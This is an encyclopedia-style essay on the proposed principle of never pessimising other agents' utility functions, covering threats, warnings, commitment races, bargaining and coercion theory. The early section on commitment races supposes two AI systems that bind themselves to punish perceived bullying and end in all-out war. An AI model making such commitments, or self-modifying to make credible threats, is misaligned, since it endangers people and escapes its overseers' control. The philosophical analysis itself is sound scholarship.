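# Never pessimising other agents' utility functions, and how far incentives can do without threats

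## The principle, its origin, and the ideas it rests on

The principle of never pessimising other agents' utility functions is a proposed rule that an agent, whether a person, a state, a computer program or another decision-maker, should never act in order to make things worse by another agent's own standards, even to punish or deter. It comes out of discussions of threats in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. Suppose a gang tells a shopkeeper that it will burn down his shop unless he pays $300 a month. The gang has no use for a burnt shop, and arson would use petrol and risk arrest. Its only reason to burn the shop is how much the shopkeeper would hate it. The principle forbids the gang from doing so. It also forbids the shopkeeper's friends from burning down the gang leader's house to teach him a lesson, and this is the prohibition people argue about.

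In this literature, a threat is a conditional announcement of harm that the announcer would have no reason to carry out except to influence the other party. A warning is a conditional announcement of something the announcer would have reason to do anyway, such as a landlord saying he will rent the premises to someone else if the tenant stops paying. Pessimising, or inverting, a utility function means choosing an act because it is bad by that function.

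### Where the principle comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and artificial intelligence who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the compact form of the principle in a comment on Daniel Kokotajlo's post *The "Commitment Races" problem* (August 2019). The post describes a problem for agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation arose. Such agents bully whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating, and they give in whenever someone else makes a believable threat. Each therefore gains by binding itself early, before the others do and before it has thought very hard. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, and when they meet many years later they end up in all-out war,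 though neither considers itself an aggressor.

Yudkowsky replied that only agents who respond foolishly to an apparent commitment get into such races, a claim that others in the discussion disputed. He would sometimes refuse an unfair demand, but he would not look for ways to hurt whoever made it. He then guessed that adults in dath ilan, his fictional society of people who are unusually good at cooperating, would teach children the commandment "destroy all utility-function inverters (but do not invert their own utility functions)". His reason was that nobody should want reality to end up full of inverters.

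Children raised on this commandment to "destroy" would grow up ready to use force, lethal if necessary, against anyone who goes about inverting utility functions. The words in brackets limit how they may do it. They may stop an inverter, though being stopped will no doubt rank low by the inverter's own standards, but they may not search for whatever it would hate most and do that. Two acts that do the same damage to the same victim can therefore differ in whether they are allowed, depending on whether the damage is a by-product of stopping the inverter or the purpose of the act. Telling the two apart is a separate problem. The general principle keeps only the restriction in brackets and widens it. If one may not invert even an inverter's utility function, presumably one may not invert anybody's.

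The stated reason for the principle is about how many inverters there will be, not what they deserve. The idea seems to be that an agent who answers inversion with inversion becomes another inverter, so a world where everyone retaliates in kind has a great many of them. This reason is given in one sentence of a comment, and the principle needs a much fuller argument. Yudkowsky did not claim to have one. When another participant objected that nobody knows how to turn his handling of one particular game into a general theory, he agreed that there is a basic structural problem he does not know how to resolve. He had been describing properties he thought a solution would need.

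Yudkowsky has since returned to the subject of force in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay of April 2026. He recalls the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's line that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head, which he took as a boy to mean that government is violence. He now thinks the distinction between two shapes of violence is important. That distinction is relevant here because a ban on pessimising would disrupt ordinary life most where it applied to fines and prisons, though the distinction does not restate the commandment.

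### What "pessimise" means

In a later essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo uses "pessimization" more broadly, for every way in which an effort achieves the opposite of its goal. He describes two kinds that have little to do with the commandment. Building the means to deflect asteroids away from Earth may also provide the means to steer one towards it, which Ngo calls indirect pessimization. A movement may come to sabotage its own cause because its members' standing depends on the problem persisting, which he calls perverse pessimization.

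Direct pessimisation is when an enemy chooses what to do by what will harm your interests most. Ngo attributes this use of the word to Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Ngo's examples range from genocide and the terror bombing of civilians to mocking jokes that keep someone in their place. Harm as a side effect does not count, which he illustrates with prisons. A state is not pessimising a burglar if it locks him up so that he cannot burgle. It is pessimising him if it locks him up because he deserves to suffer, or to frighten other burglars, since the deterrence then works through his suffering.

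Ngo admits that the line between a means and a side effect is hard to draw, and that he knows of no principled way to separate sadism, revenge, deterrence and hurting people for gain. The lack of such a distinction is a problem for anyone who wants a modest version of the principle, since most people would forbid sadism but allow deterrence. Ngo does not propose a ban. He comes closest when he suggests that moral progress can be seen as forming agreements that limit cycles of direct pessimization, from international conventions to local norms of decency. Limiting a cycle is a weaker aim than never taking part in one. Some readers of Yudkowsky's fiction go further than Ngo and define threatening someone as being ready to minimise his utility function on purpose.

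### Utility functions and the missing zero

A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The shopkeeper's function might give 10 to keeping both his shop and his money, 7 to paying the gang, and 0 to the fire. The 7 means that he is indifferent between paying for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of keeping everything and a 30% chance of the fire, since 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. If we subtract 10 from every score, the outcomes score 0, −3 and −10, the gamble comes to 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−10) = −3, and he is still indifferent. Doubling every score wouldn't change his preferences either. In general, if *u* represents an agent's preferences, so does *au* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

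So an outcome can be bad only in comparison with some baseline. Paying the gang scores 7 on one version of the function and −3 on the other, and the minus sign doesn't show that paying is bad. A customer who takes her business across the road leaves the shopkeeper worse off than he was last month, but no worse off than if she had never moved to the town. If the baseline were the best that other people could do for him, every stranger who didn't give him money would be making him worse off. A rule against making things worse therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses a baseline, and people who choose different baselines will disagree about who has broken the rule.

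Complete inversion is an exception because it can be recognised without a baseline. An agent that always picks whatever scores lowest on *u* will pick the same act wherever the zero lies. The gang, however, wants money, and will hurt the shopkeeper only as far as hurting him pays. Most threats and punishments are limited in the same way.

### Commitments, ultimatums and disagreement points

Once the shopkeeper has refused, the gang gains nothing from him by burning his shop, so the threat works only if the gang has some way of making itself carry it out, such as a reputation it must keep up with the other shops in the street. A commitment is a choice of future behaviour that an agent makes binding in advance, so that it will act that way even if something else would be better at the time. The standard example, which also appears in *The Commitment Races problem*, is the game of Chicken, in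 which two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver sees it, because he can then only swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash. Kokotajlo also describes a friend who, as a toddler, used to tell her parents she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, and he asks the reader to imagine what would have happened if she had been able to bind herself to it.

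Much of the debate uses a still simpler game, the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide $10. The other, the responder, either accepts the division or refuses it, in which case both get nothing. They play once. A responder who cares only about the money in front of her will take $1 over nothing, so a proposer who knows this will offer $1 and keep $9. But if she has already committed to refusing anything under $9, and he knows that, the same reasoning leads him to offer her $9. Whoever commits first gets nearly everything. Yudkowsky sees this as a reason to distrust the reasoning. He starts from a fair split, meaning the division that an agent considers right and tries to make the other agent's best choice. He considers $5 each fair, and would accept a proposer's demand for $6 only some of the time, just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by demanding it.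 Agents may differ over what is fair.

The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails. In the ultimatum game, it is nothing for either player. It serves as the zero that utility functions lack, since each bargainer can measure an offer by how much it improves on failure. But a bargainer can also gain by making the other's disagreement point worse. Suppose two partners have $10 to divide, each values money in proportion to its amount, and they agree to share the gains from agreement equally. If failure leaves both with nothing, each takes $5. Now suppose one partner can bind himself to do $4 worth of damage to the other if the talks fail. Failure would leave him at $0 and her at −$4, so agreement is worth $14 more than failure to them jointly. An equal gain of $7 each gives him $7 and her $3, so he gets $2 more than he would have without the threat, and he never has to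 carry it out.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (Anthony DiGiovanni, 2023) stresses that two sides can both hate the prospect of a breakdown and still disagree about how to divide the money. There are usually many agreements that can't be improved for one party without making another worse off, and agents who could coordinate on one of them may still hold out for different ones.

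### Logical decision theory

Yudkowsky's confidence that sensible agents can do without inversion rests partly on logical decision theory, a family of theories on which an agent chooses as if settling the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Under causal decision theory, the main rival, the agent considers only what its act will bring about. Suppose the gang can predict how each shopkeeper would respond, and threatens only those who would pay. Faced with the threat, a causal reasoner compares paying with the fire, and pays. A shopkeeper who follows logical decision theory considers that if his way of deciding led him to refuse, the gang would have foreseen it and gone elsewhere. Yudkowsky invented timeless decision theory, an early member of the family, because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents with full knowledge of each other would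 have to betray one another in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by betraying whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent that follows logical decision theory is still maximising its own utility, not acting out of kindness. The theory is also unfinished. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, writing in 2018 about the version that Yudkowsky and Soares call functional decision theory, notes that the agent has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not in fact give. Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to compute the probabilities of outcomes on that supposition, and they flag this as their main open question. The essay *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* tries out the idea that this line of work was never a theory of decision in the usual sense, and renames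 it "commitment theory".

### The main views

Some hold that agents should never pessimise one another, even when provoked. Others would keep punishment, and the threat of it, to deter those who do harm. A third group expects threats to occur whatever rule anyone adopts, and wants to arrange things so that carrying one out destroys little or nothing that anyone really cares about.

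## Which harmful acts the principle forbids

To follow a rule against pessimising other agents' utility functions, an agent must know what connection between an act and another agent's preferences would break it. A very strict reading forbids an agent to leave another worse off, by the other's own standards, than the other would otherwise have been. A second reading forbids an agent to use the other's loss as a means to something it wants. A third forbids an agent to do something because the other dislikes it, when it would have acted differently if the other had not minded. The gang that burns down a shop because the owner won't pay breaks the rule on all three readings, but most other harmful acts are less clear cases.

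### Why the rule cannot forbid all harm

Suppose a baker opens a shop across the road from another bakery and takes $500 a week in sales from it. The owner of the older bakery is worse off than if the new shop had never opened, so the strict reading forbids the new shop. It also forbids outbidding another person at an auction or taking a job that somebody else wanted, so it would leave no competition.

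The strict reading also gives a veto to anyone who dislikes another agent's existence. The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, imagines a neighbour who plans to put up a monstrosity that nobody else would choose to build. You might be better off if he didn't exist, yet he has a right to build on his own land. Suppose you also hate the fact that he is alive. Every meal he eats then leaves you worse off than if he had skipped it, so he can be sure of obeying the rule only by starving. Your hatred counts because it is part of your utility function, like your other preferences. An agent would even benefit from cultivating such hatreds, since others would have to stop doing whatever it came to hate.

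The natural way to fix the principle is to count only losses that a person has a right not to suffer. That may be a sensible rule, but every case would then depend on a theory of rights instead of utility functions. For example, two people who disagreed about who owned a field would also disagree about who was pessimising whom.

### Using a loss, and acting on a dislike

A ban on using the other's loss as a means allows the new baker to open her shop, because she gains nothing from her rival's disappointment. It still forbids what the gang does. It is unclear whether the ban covers a bandit who kills a farmer to get his grain. The farmer's death is a means to the grain, but the bandit has no use for the fall in the farmer's utility, and would just as readily kill a farmer who was tired of life. Whether he uses the farmer's loss depends on how finely we describe his action, which is a version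 of Ngo's difficulty in telling means from side effects. The ban doesn't cover a sadist, because he wants his victim's suffering for its own sake and not as a means to anything else.

If the rule instead forbids doing something because the other agent dislikes it, the sadist breaks the rule and the bandit doesn't. Most people will find it odd that the rule doesn't forbid the bandit's murder, but other rules do. The principle covers only one way of harming people and need not be the whole of ethics.

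The principle forbids doing what another agent dislikes because they dislike it. A host may still leave out the mushrooms because her guest hates them, since this spares him something he dislikes. Dislike can also serve as evidence. A general who learns that the enemy would hate to lose a certain bridge may conclude that the bridge matters to the campaign, and blow it up. If he had already known its military value, their feelings would not have affected his decision.

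An observer also can't always recognise pessimising from an agent's choices alone. In chess, whatever is good for one player is bad for the other, so a player who wants to win and a player who wants to make her opponent lose will choose the same moves. To tell them apart, we would have to know what each would do against an opponent who didn't mind losing.

### Parfit's threats and warnings

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) distinguishes warnings from threats in a way that requires no knowledge of motives. Suppose someone announces that he will do X unless you do Y. Parfit calls this a warning if X would be worse for you but not for him, and a threat if X would be worse for both of you.

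Suppose a manufacturer tells a supplier that it will buy elsewhere unless the supplier cuts its price by 5%. If the manufacturer has found another seller who is 5% cheaper, it would lose nothing by leaving, and the supplier may be glad to know. If there is no such seller, the statement is a threat, because leaving would hurt both firms.

Parfit asks which dispositions it would be in our interest to have if nobody could deceive anybody, rather than proposing to ban threats. He notes that believable threats could protect a person from aggressors but could also enslave people, and he goes on to consider the disposition to ignore threats. One of his examples is someone who won't cooperate unless he gets the largest share of the benefits. This is close to the ultimatum game, and it means that withholding cooperation can be a threat in Parfit's sense, even without violence or destruction of property.

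Because the definition depends only on payoffs, it gives odd results when an agent has unusual payoffs. An arsonist who enjoys fires enough to outweigh the cost of the petrol counts as only giving a warning. The gang may too, since burning one shop could frighten the rest of the street into paying and leave the gang better off overall. To get the right answer, we have to leave out whatever the gang gains through other people's fear, which requires asking why it would burn the shop.

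### Two questions about motive

Readers of Yudkowsky's fiction have tried to work out what it means to minimise someone's utility function on purpose. One suggests that an agent does this when it would act only if the other agent disliked the act. The test is whether it would still act if the other agent were indifferent.

Suppose a civilisation builds an interstellar highway through an inhabited planet because that is the fastest route. It passes the test, however much the inhabitants object, since it would have taken the same route if they hadn't cared. It fails if it would have gone round the planet had the inhabitants not minded, but goes through it because they do. If the builders want the planet gone for some reason of their own, they still pass as long as they would have destroyed it even if the inhabitants hadn't minded. The test therefore allows a great deal of harm and rules out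 only harm done because the victims object to it.

The principle is also lenient about mixed motives. A landlord who enjoys evicting people but would have evicted this tenant anyway does not violate it. A stricter version could forbid any act done even partly because the other agent dislikes it, but the verdict would then often depend on feelings that made no difference to what happened.

Another proposal from the same discussions, the no-influence test, separates acts you would still do if they could not change the target's behaviour from acts you would not. Exiling killers protects the people they leave behind, even if it makes none of the killers less inclined to kill. But burning the shop achieves nothing for the gang if nobody ever pays because of it.

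The no-influence test needs tightening in two places. First, it has to be applied to the gang's policy of burning shops, by asking whether the gang would have that policy if it influenced nobody, including other shopkeepers. When the gang sets the fire, the shopkeeper has already refused and the fire can't change his answer, so a gang that carried out its threat purely from habit would pass if we tested only that act. Second, "change their behaviour" has to mean changing what people choose. A lock would be pointless if it didn't change what a burglar does, but it works by keeping him out, whatever he decides.

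An act can fail one test and pass the other. Someone who takes revenge in secret, expecting nobody ever to learn of it, passes the no-influence test, because he isn't trying to change anyone's conduct. He fails the indifference test, because harming someone who didn't mind wouldn't be revenge. A man who drugs his business partner to make him sign a contract fails the no-influence test, because he wouldn't bother if the drug had no effect on what his partner did. He passes the indifference test, because he would use the drug just as gladly if his partner didn't object. The gang fails both tests because it uses what people dislike to influence them, and this combination matters most for threats.

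### Nozick on coercion and exchange

In a 1969 essay, Nozick approached the problem from the victim's side. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if he doesn't comply, and an offer is a proposal to make him better off if he does, so telling them apart requires a baseline for comparison. According to Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Nozick used both a statistical baseline (what would normally happen) and a moral baseline (what morality requires).

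What normally happens and what morality requires usually agree, but they differ in Nozick's best-known example. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, and one day says that he won't beat him tomorrow if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick uses whichever course of events the recipient prefers as the baseline. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal counts as a threat.

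Nozick did not always use the moral baseline. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* criticises him for shifting from one framework to the other, and contrasts the slave with an addict whose supplier usually sells him a dose for $20 but now demands that he also do something disagreeable. Nozick judges this case by the normal course of events, which makes the new demand a threat. Harry Frankfurt objected that such a baseline is unstable. A merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than before, but *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on Frankfurt's view, treats this as only a poorer offer.

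The problem with a baseline made of rights is that it may not cover refusals to rescue. Throwing a woman overboard violates her rights, but it's less clear that refusing to pull her out of the water does. If refusing doesn't, a passer-by could demand an enormous sum for an easy rescue without threatening her, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Notes to Coercion* observe.

Nozick also considered the motives of the person making the threat. An earlier handout in the same course, *Coercion* (2026), discusses his example of an employer who says he will close the business if his workers vote for a union. If he would rather stay open, and resolves to close only to sway the vote, he is threatening them. If he would rather close than deal with a union, and says so to inform them, he is warning them. The disputed case is an employer who really would close, but who announces it in the hope of changing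 the result. The handout compares him to a teacher who tells a lazy student that he is going to fail. She wants to frighten him into working, but she hasn't decided to fail him for that purpose. On this view, whether the announcement is a threat depends on the reason for the act, not the reason for announcing it. A rule against pessimising needs the same distinction, or it would stop people from giving useful warnings.

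In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick adds a test for payments. Buying bread leaves you better off than if the baker had nothing to do with you, but paying someone not to harm you leaves you no better off than if he had nothing to do with you. That alone does not make the exchange unproductive, because a neighbour who sincerely wants to put up an ugly building may sell you his agreement not to. The exchange is unproductive if he never wanted the building and drew up the plans only so that you would pay him to abandon them. If everyone knew such deals were impossible, he would never have drawn up the plans, and you would have kept your money and still had no ugly building next door.

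Blackmail is unproductive for the same reason, though Nozick allows someone to charge for what they give up by keeping a secret. Suppose a biographer finds a scandal that would add $2,000 to her royalties, and its subject would pay $50,000 to keep it out of the book. Under Nozick's rule, she may charge him $2,000. The economist Murray Rothbard thought she could charge whatever he would pay, since silence is a service like any other and no violence is involved.

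Nozick also saw that this way of measuring gives an advantage to people with nasty tastes. A writer who delights in exposing secrets gives up more by staying silent, and Nozick concedes that such a writer may charge differently. He doesn't allow the same for a racketeer who enjoys hurting people, on the grounds that moral constraints forbid the violence anyway. So his account also relies on rights, at least where the harm is violent.

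### Six cases

In the table below, "yes" counts against the act. The robber would rather not fire, since a shot would bring the police. The blackmailer would gain nothing from publishing except pressure. The landlord has another tenant waiting. The bandits have demanded half of a village's grain, and if the farmers refuse, the bandits will kill them and take all of it. The person who refuses $1 is the responder in an ultimatum game in which the proposer wants to keep $9.

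| Act | Worse for both sides? | Only because the target minds? | Only to influence choices? | Below Nozick's baseline? | Unproductive exchange? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robber shoots a victim who won't pay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blackmailer publishes the secret | Yes, if publishing costs him anything | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Landlord evicts for unpaid rent | No | No | No | No | No |
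| Bandits kill the farmers and take the grain | No | No | No | Yes | On one condition of two |
| Responder refuses $1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Victim kills an aggressor in self-defence | No | No | No | No | Nothing is for sale |

Some of these answers depend on details. If the landlord had no one else to rent to and would leave the flat empty only to frighten the building's other tenants, he would be in the same position as the gang. A blackmailer who loses nothing by publishing is only giving a warning by Parfit's definition, which seems wrong. His case is disputed on the moral baseline because publishing a true story may be legitimate. Kiener reports that some philosophers deal with this by objecting to the link between the act and the demand, as when someone threatens to report a person's real crimes unless she enrols in a clinical trial.

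The baseline and exchange tests give different verdicts from the others on the bandits and the responder. Anderson's *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* helps to explain why by distinguishing accounts of coercion that look at how the victim's situation changes from accounts that look at the coercer. The farmers' situation becomes dreadful whatever the bandits' reasons are, so the bandits fail any test based on the farmers' situation. If we look only at the bandits' reasons, we see that they want grain and don't care what the farmers feel. The bandits meet one of Nozick's two conditions for an unproductive exchange, since the farmers would be better off if there were no bandits. They don't meet the other, because they want something besides payment for leaving.

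The responder is a harder case for supporters of the principle, because Yudkowsky himself would sometimes refuse unfair demands. Refusing costs her $1 and the proposer $9. She would presumably take the dollar if her refusal could influence nobody, and she would also take it if he didn't care about money. The reader who suggested the indifference test could not say how it applies here, since the game assumes that both players want the money, and a split can hardly be unfair if only one of them does. Taken literally, though, the test counts against her. Nozick's tests permit her refusal, because the proposer has no claim on her consent, and by accepting she would give him $9 that he couldn't have had without her.

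One way to defend her is to build fairness into the definition, so that a demand counts as a threat only if it is an attempt to get more than well-coordinated rational agents could get on average, at other people's expense. Refusing anything under $5 isn't a threat, because both players can still have $5, but refusing anything under $9 is. The reader who proposed this still considered a fixed cut-off at half a borderline threat, since a small change in the game could turn it into a real one. If the fair share fell to $4.90, a person who insisted on $5 would be making a threat. The definition also requires agents to agree on what is fair before they can identify a threat, and they may disagree.

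### Whether destroying inverters passes

Obeying Yudkowsky's commandment to destroy inverters without inverting their utility functions would break a ban on all harm, but it can pass the indifference test. Someone who kills an inverter to stop it would still kill it if it had no wish to survive. The killer fails the test by choosing a slow death over an equally effective quick one because the inverter would hate it more.

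A further problem is that stopping a wrongdoer can be expensive. In Yudkowsky's fiction, a citizen of dath ilan will track down a thief even when the search costs more than the stolen shirt. Suppose the shirt is worth $20 and the search costs $200. If catching this thief prevents him from stealing more than ten other shirts, the search is worth its cost to society even if no other thief ever hears of it. If he would have stolen only two more, the remaining reason for the search is to discourage other thieves, and whatever the citizen does to him discourages them because they would dislike it. So the commandment satisfies its own rule when stopping the inverter is reason enough to take the trouble of destroying it. A society that hunted inverters beyond that point, as a lesson to others, would be relying on the deterrence that the principle is supposed to rule out. A society that followed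 the principle could still welcome deterrence as a by-product.

### Threats that pass for warnings

If agents resist threats but respond sensibly to warnings, anyone who wants to threaten them has a reason to disguise the threat as a warning. Another reader of the fiction raised this objection using the example of the bandits and farmers. Bandits who really would kill for the grain are not making a threat in the technical sense, so the farmers may give in to them. Bandits who wouldn't kill anyone should therefore behave as if they would, and the farmers have to guess which kind they are facing, which is a much more complicated policy than "don't give in to threats".

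The philosopher Hillel Steiner's test shows how much depends on the guess. In *Coercive Offers*, Stevens sets it out with three quantities: *a* is how good things are for the target if he complies, *b* how good they are if he refuses, and *n* how good they would have been if nobody had made the proposal. A proposal is an offer if *a* > *b* = *n*, a threat if *n* > *a* > *b*, and a mixture that Steiner calls a "throffer" if *a* > *n* > *b*. Suppose the farmers score 10 for keeping all their grain, 5 for keeping half, and −90 for being dead. If the bandits would otherwise have gone home, *n* is 10 and they are making a threat. If they would otherwise have killed everyone, *n* is −90 and their demand for half the grain is an offer. Stevens rejects the test for a different reason, which is that an offer remains an offer even when the target does better by refusing it. But the test does capture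 a real difference between the two bands, since farmers who couldn't understand the bandits' language would be safe from the first band but killed by the second.

The same scores explain why bandits can gain by bluffing. If the farmers think there is a probability *q* that the bandits will kill them for refusing, refusing is worth 10(1 − *q*) − 90*q*, or 10 − 100*q*, and handing over the grain is worth 5. They should hand it over if *q* is above 5%. If slightly more than one band in twenty is serious, and the farmers can't tell them apart, all the bands get their grain. If the farmers refused everyone, the serious bands would kill them.

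The farmers do have some evidence about what the bandits will do. Bandits who gain by killing people must also convince the farmers that they will spare those who pay, since otherwise the farmers have no reason to pay. A band that comes back every autumn needs somebody to grow next year's grain, so it is easier for the farmers to believe that it will spare those who pay and harder to believe that it would kill those who don't.

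Agents could also acquire a real desire to do harm instead of pretending to have one. The bandits could recruit men who like killing, or an agent could alter its own mind so that failing to carry out a threat became painful to it. It could then truthfully say that it was making no threat and was only reporting what it had become. Nozick's neighbour suggests an answer, because his plan counts against him if he formed it in order to be paid for dropping it. Similarly, we can ask whether an agent would have acquired its taste for harm if that taste could never have influenced anyone. This test works well for deliberate changes but much less well for inherited traits. Human anger may have evolved partly because it makes other people careful, but an angry person didn't choose that.

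From here on, the principle forbids only what an agent does because another agent dislikes it. The main check is the indifference test, which applies to whole policies, to the amount of harm an agent chooses, and to preferences the agent gave itself in order to influence others. By this standard the bandits are not pessimising, though they can still be condemned on other grounds. A responder who turns down $1 only because the proposer will mind losing $9 does violate the principle, unless some account of fairness can excuse her.

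## The case for never pessimising

The main argument for the principle is about threats, which often give an agent a reason to do something that another agent would hate. The argument has four steps.

1. A threatener gets nothing it wants from the harm itself, so it makes a threat only if it expects the threat to work.
2. Threats don't work on an agent whose policy is to ignore them.
3. A threatener that can predict this policy has no reason to threaten that agent.
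4. So among agents who can predict one another's policies, and who all ignore threats, nobody gains anything by threatening.

All four steps rely on self-interest, so neither agent has to care what happens to the other. The target refuses because refusing discourages threats, and the threatener holds back because a threat would be wasted effort. The argument doesn't apply to a sadist, who wants to harm his victim whether or not the victim complies.

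### When a threat pays

The first step is slightly too strong, because making threats can be worthwhile even if some of them fail. We can work out how many from an example in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* by Tobias Baumann, who researches ways to prevent suffering on a very large scale. Alice and Bob each have $10,000, and each values money in proportion to its amount. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money, but pressing it costs her $500. She says she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. If he pays, she has $11,000 and he has $9,000. If he refuses and she presses the button, she has $9,500 and he has nothing.

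Suppose Bob pays with probability *q*, and Alice always presses the button if he refuses. She gains $1,000 with probability *q* and loses $500 with probability 1 − *q*. The threat is worth making only if 1000*q* > 500(1 − *q*), so *q* must be above one third. In general, if the threatener gains *G* from success and loses *L* from failure, *q* must be above *L*/(*G* + *L*). If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000 instead of $500, *q* would have to be above five sixths.

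Bob is choosing between a certain loss of $1,000 and a risk of losing $10,000, so he should pay only if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that Alice will press the button. If he can tell that she is bluffing, he keeps his money. She therefore has to be ready to press it, which costs her money when people refuse. If she could bluff instead, a failed threat would cost her nothing, and any chance of payment would make it worthwhile.

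A smaller demand is harder to resist. If Alice asks for $10, Bob should pay even if the chance that she is serious is only slightly above one in a thousand, at least if he considers this threat alone. But people who learn that he has paid may decide to threaten him too. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives this as a reason why giving in can cost much more than the sum demanded, and as a possible explanation of why so many people feel strongly that one shouldn't do it.

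### How good the predictions have to be

The third step assumes that Alice can predict what people will do. Suppose she is right 90% of the time about both those who would pay and those who would refuse. She threatens only people she expects to pay, and always presses the button if they refuse. Someone who would pay has a 90% chance of losing $1,000, for an average loss of $900. Someone who would refuse has only a 10% chance of being threatened, but then loses $10,000, for an average loss of $1,000. Paying is therefore the slightly better policy. Refusing becomes better only if Alice is right more than about 91% of the time. If she carried out only half of her threats, that threshold would fall to about 83%.

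What everyone else would do also matters. Suppose that 100 people out of 1,000 would pay. Alice threatens 90 of them and, by mistake, 90 of the 900 who would refuse. Half of her threats succeed, which is more than the third she needs to break even, and she makes $45,000. The 90 people who refused lose everything. But if only 40 of the 1,000 would pay, she threatens 36 of them and 96 of the others, and loses $12,000. She would then do better to threaten nobody, which would keep even the 40 who would pay safe.

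People who refuse to pay therefore protect everyone else, at some risk to themselves. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares measures against extortion to a public goods game, in which everyone benefits from the work but is tempted to leave it to others. If Alice is right 90% of the time and threats are still profitable, a person who considers only his own money will pay, although he would be safer if everyone refused.

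### Reasons not to make threats

None of this gives Alice a reason not to threaten people who she knows will give in. An agent could ignore every threat it received and still profit from threatening agents who don't. A supporter of the principle needs separate reasons why it shouldn't make such threats, and some of these are moral.

One reason never to pessimise is that threats sometimes fail. The target may not believe the threat, may not understand it, or may be too proud to give in. If nine people in ten pay, Alice makes an average of $850 per threat, and the people she threatens lose an average of $1,900, because one in ten of them loses everything. Carrying on is in her interest, but the moral objection is that she makes other people lose more than twice what she gains.

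Baumann suggests a way self-interest might count against the threats after all. An agent could choose its policy as if it didn't yet know whether it would be making threats or receiving them, and it could believe that similar agents will choose as it does. Each of Alice's threats costs the two sides a combined $1,050 on average, so an agent equally likely to be on either side would expect to lose $525 per threat and would prefer that nobody made any. But Alice already knows that she has the button, and if her restraint has no connection with anyone else's, she gives up $850 for each threat she doesn't make.

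Retaliation gives her another self-interested reason not to make threats, though an uncertain one. People she threatens, and others who hear about it, may refuse to trade with her afterwards. But gangsters and school bullies can gain respect by carrying out threats, and Baumann only tentatively expects a threatener's reputation to suffer in most cases. Retaliation can also spread to people who never threatened anyone. An agent that builds weapons to answer threats looks much like one that builds them to make threats, so its neighbours may arm themselves.

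The most important moral reason is that harm done to carry out a threat is likely to be worse than other harm. A thief who steals a car wants the car and has no reason to make the loss worse for its owner. A threatener, however, has a reason to look for whatever the target would find most terrible, while doing as little harm to itself as possible. Alice's button costs Bob 20 times what it costs her. If it also destroyed all her own money, he would find it hard to take her seriously. So threateners will favour threats that would do great damage to the target and little to themselves. When such a threat fails and the threatener carries it out, the result may be close to the worst thing that could have happened to the target. This is why Baumann treats threats as a possible source of suffering on a vast scale, and why some people propose surrogate goals, which are goals added to an agent to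 draw threats away from anything it really cares about.

Yudkowsky's own reason is that nobody should want reality to end up full of inverters, which combines morality and self-interest. If threats work, the agents who make them will prosper and others will copy them. Every potential target has a selfish reason to want to avoid this, but one agent's restraint may do little to prevent it, so each agent's reason to hold back is mostly moral.

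These moral reasons are weaker when a threat is almost certain to work. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka describes a nation that can reliably prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. The nation is confident that the threat will work if it really intends to retaliate, but it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate if attacked. According to *Nuclear Intentions* (Dworkin 1985), Kavka and David Lewis thought that making such a threat and carrying it out raise separate moral questions, whereas Dworkin and David Gauthier thought that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no further justification. A rule against pessimising that applies to whole policies forbids both the threat and the retaliation, even if the threat would have saved millions of lives and never had to be carried out.

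### Parfit's island

Parfit argues from self-interest alone to a conclusion close to the principle. He adds to his world without deception the assumption that nobody ever does what he believes will be worse for himself. A person could then gain by becoming a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats even when this is bad for him. Everybody would believe him and give him what he asked for.

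In Parfit's example My Slavery, two people share a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and threatens to blow up the island unless the other works for him. Killing him would be no use, because his bomb will explode unless he regularly dials a secret number. The slave does better to obey, as long as his life is still worth living. But if he can make himself a threat-ignorer, and his master can see that he has done so, the slave is free, because the master has no reason to make a further threat that would only get them both killed.

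Parfit then has the master forget for a moment that anything has changed and threaten to blow them both up unless the other man hands over a coconut he has just picked. The threat-ignorer refuses, and they both die. Parfit thinks it was rational for the man to become a threat-ignorer, since he was almost certain to gain a great deal at a small risk. But he thinks refusing to hand over the coconut was irrational, because it was disastrous for the man and better for no one. So it can be rational to acquire a disposition even though it will sometimes be irrational to act on it.

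In an appendix, Parfit works out what happens as more people learn to ignore threats. While everyone else still gives in to threats, a person gains most by being a threat-fulfiller. He gains less as others learn to ignore threats, and nothing once they all do. His readiness to carry out threats is then only a danger to him, since he might foolishly make one. But he still needs to ignore threats, because a few people would exploit him if he didn't. Parfit concludes that each person would very probably do best to be a trustworthy threat-ignorer, who keeps his promises and never gives in to threats.

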